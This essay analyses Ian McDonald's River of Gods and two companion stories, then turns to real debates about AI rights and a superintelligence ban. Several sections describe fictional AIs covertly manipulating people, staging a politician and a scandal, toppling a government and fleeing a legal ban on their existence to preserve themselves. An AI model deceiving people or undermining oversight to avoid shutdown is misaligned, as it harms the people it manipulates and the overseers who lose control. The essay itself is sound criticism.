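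The most interesting criticism is in *2004 BSFA* (2011), a review on the blog SF Winners. The reviewer loved the first five hundred pages and gave the novel an A, but found the end "a little shaky" and had begun to notice the same weakness in other cyberpunk novels about AI. In the reviewer's view, their plots always build towards apotheosis, the moment when something becomes a god, which is very hard to write in a satisfying or original way.

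Because McDonald insists that these minds are nothing like ours, he could hardly follow one through the opening and report what it felt. Monsen complains that the aeais seem too human when he does let readers get close to them. So the narrative stays with the people on the ground, who see a white light, and that is a little flat after such a long build-up. The Tabernacle partly makes up for it. It is the only glimpse McDonald gives of what the aeais did afterwards, and he shows it to readers long before the aeais leave, when it still looks like a puzzle about aliens.

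## Do the aeais leave in peace, and could they have stayed?

The aeais conquer nobody, but it's hard to say they leave in peace. In the weeks before they go, Bharat suffers a smear campaign, an assassination and riots, and the aeais are very probably involved in them. Whether they could have stayed is a harder question, and McDonald wrote two more stories that bear on it, one set before the escape and one long after.

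The aeais' aims suggest that they left in peace. Strange Horizons describes the tangle of human stories as a canvas on which the gods "seek to chart their own salvation", and they didn't need to rule humans to achieve that. They also spent their money on a collider, which is a poor weapon and was of no further use to them once they had gone through the opening.

The aeais could also have done a great deal of damage. Aj can order a military robot to stop, so she could presumably order it to shoot. If the aeais built the sphere inside Darnley 285, they also kept the asteroid from hitting the Earth for billions of years, although they had selfish reasons for that, since they came from Earth themselves. On this reading, Mr Nandha spends the book defending his world against aeais that only want to leave it.

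### Who brought down the government?

*2004 BSFA* reports hints that powerful aeais are manipulating all the characters. Hints alone are weak evidence, and the evidence of manipulation is stronger for some events than for others.

It is best for N.K. Jivanjee's movement. Shenoy, who was trying not to spoil the book, calls Jivanjee a man whose sole aim is to bring down the government. Shenoy is right about the aim, but Jivanjee almost certainly isn't human. According to Vector, *Town and Country* and all its players are part of one superintelligent aeai, which used them to study how people make stories of their lives. That aeai had long run actors who didn't exist, even giving them private lives for the gossip columns, and a party leader is a similar role. This would also explain why Najia, of all the reporters in Varanasi, gets both the interview with the soap star and the leaks from Jivanjee.

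If the aeai invented Jivanjee, it also exposed Shaheen Badoor Khan, whom Shenoy calls the only person standing in Jivanjee's way. Tal, the nute Khan is drawn to, designs sets for *Town and Country* and so unknowingly works for the same aeai. The aeai was therefore very well placed to find out about the two of them, or perhaps to bring them together. The scandal ruins Khan and leads to the fall of the government, as Jivanjee had wanted.

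The aeais' role in the killing of the prime minister, Sajida Rana, and in the riots is less certain. There is no good evidence that an aeai ordered either. Strange Horizons notes that the scheming in Varanasi works partly by exploiting religious intolerance already common in the city. But the aeai behind *Town and Country* had probably studied its audience more closely than any politician could. If it let a Hindu fundamentalist movement learn that the prime minister's Muslim adviser was secretly attached to a nute, it must have had a fair idea of what would happen to Muslims and nutes.

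The people who suffered for this had done the aeais little or no harm. Bharat had never signed the Hamilton Acts, but Rana lost her life, Khan lost his career, and mobs attacked people who had probably never heard of a Generation Three. Aj may have the strongest complaint, because she didn't volunteer to be what Vector calls a tool for aeais trying to understand humanity.

The aeais may have brought down a government that was more or less sheltering them because they needed time. Najia decides that the aeai's interest in her childhood wasn't "a ploy for time", but she would hardly have considered the idea unless the aeai was running out of it. Nandha was getting close, and chaos in the country would make his manhunt harder. Or the aeais may have wanted Jivanjee in office to keep the Acts out for good, in which case they did intend to rule, at least in one country and for a while. They may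 have wanted only safety, but they seem to have been willing to take over a state to get it.

### What it takes to leave

An aeai needs a reason to go, aims it can pursue elsewhere, and a way out that is easier than a war if it is to leave instead of fighting. *River of Gods* more or less supplies all three, and removing any one of them would change the ending a good deal.

Without the Hamilton Acts, the aeais would have no police to run from, but they might leave anyway. In Stanisław Lem's *Golem XIV* (1981), an American military supercomputer loses interest in strategy, lectures scientists on the limits of the human mind and finally falls silent, apparently because it has moved on to something people can't follow. In Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013), a man falls in love with his operating system, and she leaves him, fondly, along with all the others of her kind, because she has outgrown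 the human world. Neither is running from a ban. McDonald's aeais might have left in the same way, but without a deadline they would have had much less reason to bring down a government first.

The new universe suits the aeais' aims less well than one might expect. The *Town and Country* aeai wanted "the drama of the real, the fountainhead from which all story flows" from Najia. As far as anyone knows, there are no people on the other side of the opening, so by leaving it gave up the thing that interested it most. It would have stayed if it had wanted that drama more than safety. A Generation Three that can't do without people would not necessarily be good for them, particularly one that already runs their favourite show and probably their opposition party.

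Without the collider, the aeais could only have hidden or fought. Hiding was getting harder, since Awadh had already driven them out and Nandha was hunting them in Bharat. They would probably have kept doing what they did in the last weeks before the escape, indefinitely. They could give up a friendly government that they needed for only three weeks, but if they had stayed they would have needed one permanently and could not have risked it losing an election. The peace at the end of the novel therefore depends at least as much on convenient invented physics as on the aeais' good nature.

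The aeais leave voluntarily only in roughly the sense that someone hands over a wallet at gunpoint voluntarily, since they could refuse and be killed. Vector writes of the Generation Threes "seeking refuge" in Bharat's data-havens, and "refugees" seems a better word for them than "emigrants". But they are far cleverer than the people threatening them, and possibly stronger, and they have a lot of choice about how to leave, if little about whether to. The way they leave spares the Earth a war between people and machines but still harms Bharat.

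### A marriage in Delhi

McDonald explored what staying might look like, on a small scale, in *The Djinn's Wife* (2006). The dancer Esha marries the aeai diplomat A.J. Rao in Delhi as Awadh moves towards signing the Acts. The narrator, who was born in Ladakh but grew up on a mother's stories of Delhi, tells it like a Sufi legend or a soap opera. According to Vector, the couple court and have the wedding of the season, but then the relationship breaks down.

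Delhi society finds a place for the marriage. An elderly relative tells Esha that it is "like marrying a Muslim, or even a Christian", because Rao is not a real person. The remark insults Muslims and Christians as well as Rao, but it puts him in a category the family already has, and families sometimes come to accept such husbands. The couple also work out an unorthodox way of making love.

So the law isn't the only reason for the break-up. Vector's reviewer thinks that resistance to change helps to doom the marriage, and compares Esha with the girl in *The Little Goddess*. The reviewer argues that each heroine's fate depends on how far she is willing to integrate with the aeais around her. The girl goes much further than Esha. As a child goddess in Kathmandu, she kept her sanity by splitting off part of herself, which doctors would call a dissociative disorder. When she later has to share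 her head with aeais, the split starts to look like an adaptation. Her story is encouraging in some ways, though few people could do what she does.

The romance may also not have been Rao's own. He belongs to the cast of *Town and Country*, and the aeai behind the show was studying how people live out stories, so it may have staged the courtship. Vector's reviewer leaves that possibility open. If the aeai did stage it, it used Esha much as it later used Najia, but for longer.

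The law makes the consequences of failure worse. Human couples who fall out can divorce, but Rao faces destruction once Awadh signs, whether or not he has been a good husband. The reviewer says the characters in McDonald's two stories have free will but not free choice, which could also describe the Generation Threes.

One unhappy marriage is weak evidence about whole populations. Rao is also a fairly modest outlaw, who holds down a job, gets married and quarrels with his wife. The Acts don't distinguish between him and a mind that is present in every network and has views about who should govern. It's easy to imagine Delhi tolerating thousands like Rao, but much less clear that it could tolerate the other kind.

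### Varanasi after they have gone

*Vishnu at the Cat Circus* (2009), a novella of nearly a hundred pages in the collection *Cyberabad Days*, is set years after the escape. According to Vector's review of the collection, it is McDonald's most complete description of this future. The narrator, Vishnu, is one of the genetically engineered children of the rich. He says his parents had him designed to be a god. He now travels along the Ganges with a circus of stray cats.

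In the opening, which Worlds Without End reprints on its *Vishnu at the Cat Circus* page, he is in the town of Chunar. Drought and "flashfire wars" have emptied it, along with many other towns near Varanasi. Sand has piled up against the houses and abandoned cars. The few people left hide when he rings his bicycle bell, and he can't offer his audience tea because the cats need the water. From the old fort he can see the Jyotirlinga over Varanasi, "higher than the sky, for it ran all the way into another universe". The rain at the end of the novel evidently relieved the water shortage only briefly.

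None of this is clearly the aeais' fault. Vishnu blames the drought and the wars, and he traces India's troubles back to the War of Schism, which broke up the country before he was born. He calls the present the Age of Kali, which in Hindu tradition is the last and worst of the ages. He names his brother Shiv (not the gangster of the novel), a businessman and household name, as its "inadvertent harbinger".

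Shiv seems to have changed into something else, because Vishnu says he cannot imagine what his brother has become. The air around Chunar is thick with devas, a Sanskrit word for gods, and Vishnu mentions that he is disconnected from the "deva-net", so other people presumably are on it. *2010 Hugo nominee, novella* (2010) notes that technology makes Vishnu, a designed god, obsolete before he reaches adulthood. Another reader's review, also titled *Vishnu at the Cat Circus* (2010), takes the main theme to be how progress leaves the poor behind and how little they may be able to do about it. The people hiding in the doorways of Chunar fit that reading well.

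So the departure ended the quarrel between the Generation Threes and the Krishna Cops, who could no longer reach them, but it left open how people should live with minds greater than their own. Within one long lifetime, people in India have powerful new minds to deal with, some of which may once have been their relatives. The tower is still standing, and Vishnu is on his way to its foot to meet his brother. The same reader's review says the novella ends without making clear whether he will succeed.

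In his interview with Locus, McDonald talked about the conflict in Northern Ireland, which he had lived through for thirty years and which had more or less ended. He thought the process was simple: "Let the 'enemy' speak and learn what they want." One might or might not find something in it to live with, but at least one would know. He didn't apply the remark to aeais, but people in *River of Gods* seldom try this with them. Najia comes closest, and she is after a story. The aeais aren't free to answer honestly either, because a Generation Three that came forward to say what it wanted would be confessing to a capital offence.

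### Rights or a ban

Some people now argue that real law is heading for the same trap. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Salib and the philosopher Goldstein expect AI companies to build systems that carry out long-term plans of their own and, by default, pursue goals that people don't share. They describe the result as a prisoner's dilemma, in which two sides each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off. People can secure control by striking first if the AIs intend to hold off, and striking first is still their better option if the AIs intend to strike. The AIs can reason in the same way about people, so both sides attack, although both would have preferred peace. Salib and Goldstein think existing law makes this worse.

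Their remedy is to let AIs own property, make contracts and sue those who wrong them, as companies can. They think a right not to suffer needless harm would do little on its own, because it gives neither side much to gain from the other. If an AI can keep what it earns, it and its customers have a reason to go on trading, and both would lose all future trade in a war.

The aeais in *River of Gods* already had some of these rights by fraud. Odeco, their probable front, could hold money and make deals because the law allows companies to. Its deal with Ray Power gave each side something it wanted and is about the most peaceful thing the aeais do in the book. In politics, where they had no lawful standing, they seem to have worked through an invented politician and a scandal. This contrast seems to partly support Salib and Goldstein's argument, but rich people with full legal rights also meddle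 in politics, and an aeai with a lawful fortune might have meddled more. The argument also assumes that AIs gain more by trading than by taking, which is easier to believe of A.J. Rao than of a Generation Three.

Others would prefer that nobody build such a thing. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done "safely and controllably". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, the AI pioneer Hinton and Steve Bannon among its backers, and tens of thousands of people have signed. Many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around ten percent. Anyone who takes that figure seriously has a strong reason to stop before a superintelligence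 exists, because afterwards people may no longer be able to decide what rights it gets.

The Hamilton Acts outlaw aeais that are already running, including some with jobs and one with a wife, so they create fugitives. A ban on development would create none if everyone obeyed it, because there would be nobody to flee. McDonald's premise counts against a ban that comes late or has loopholes. The Generation Threes already exist when Awadh signs the Acts, and Bharat, just downriver, welcomes the business.
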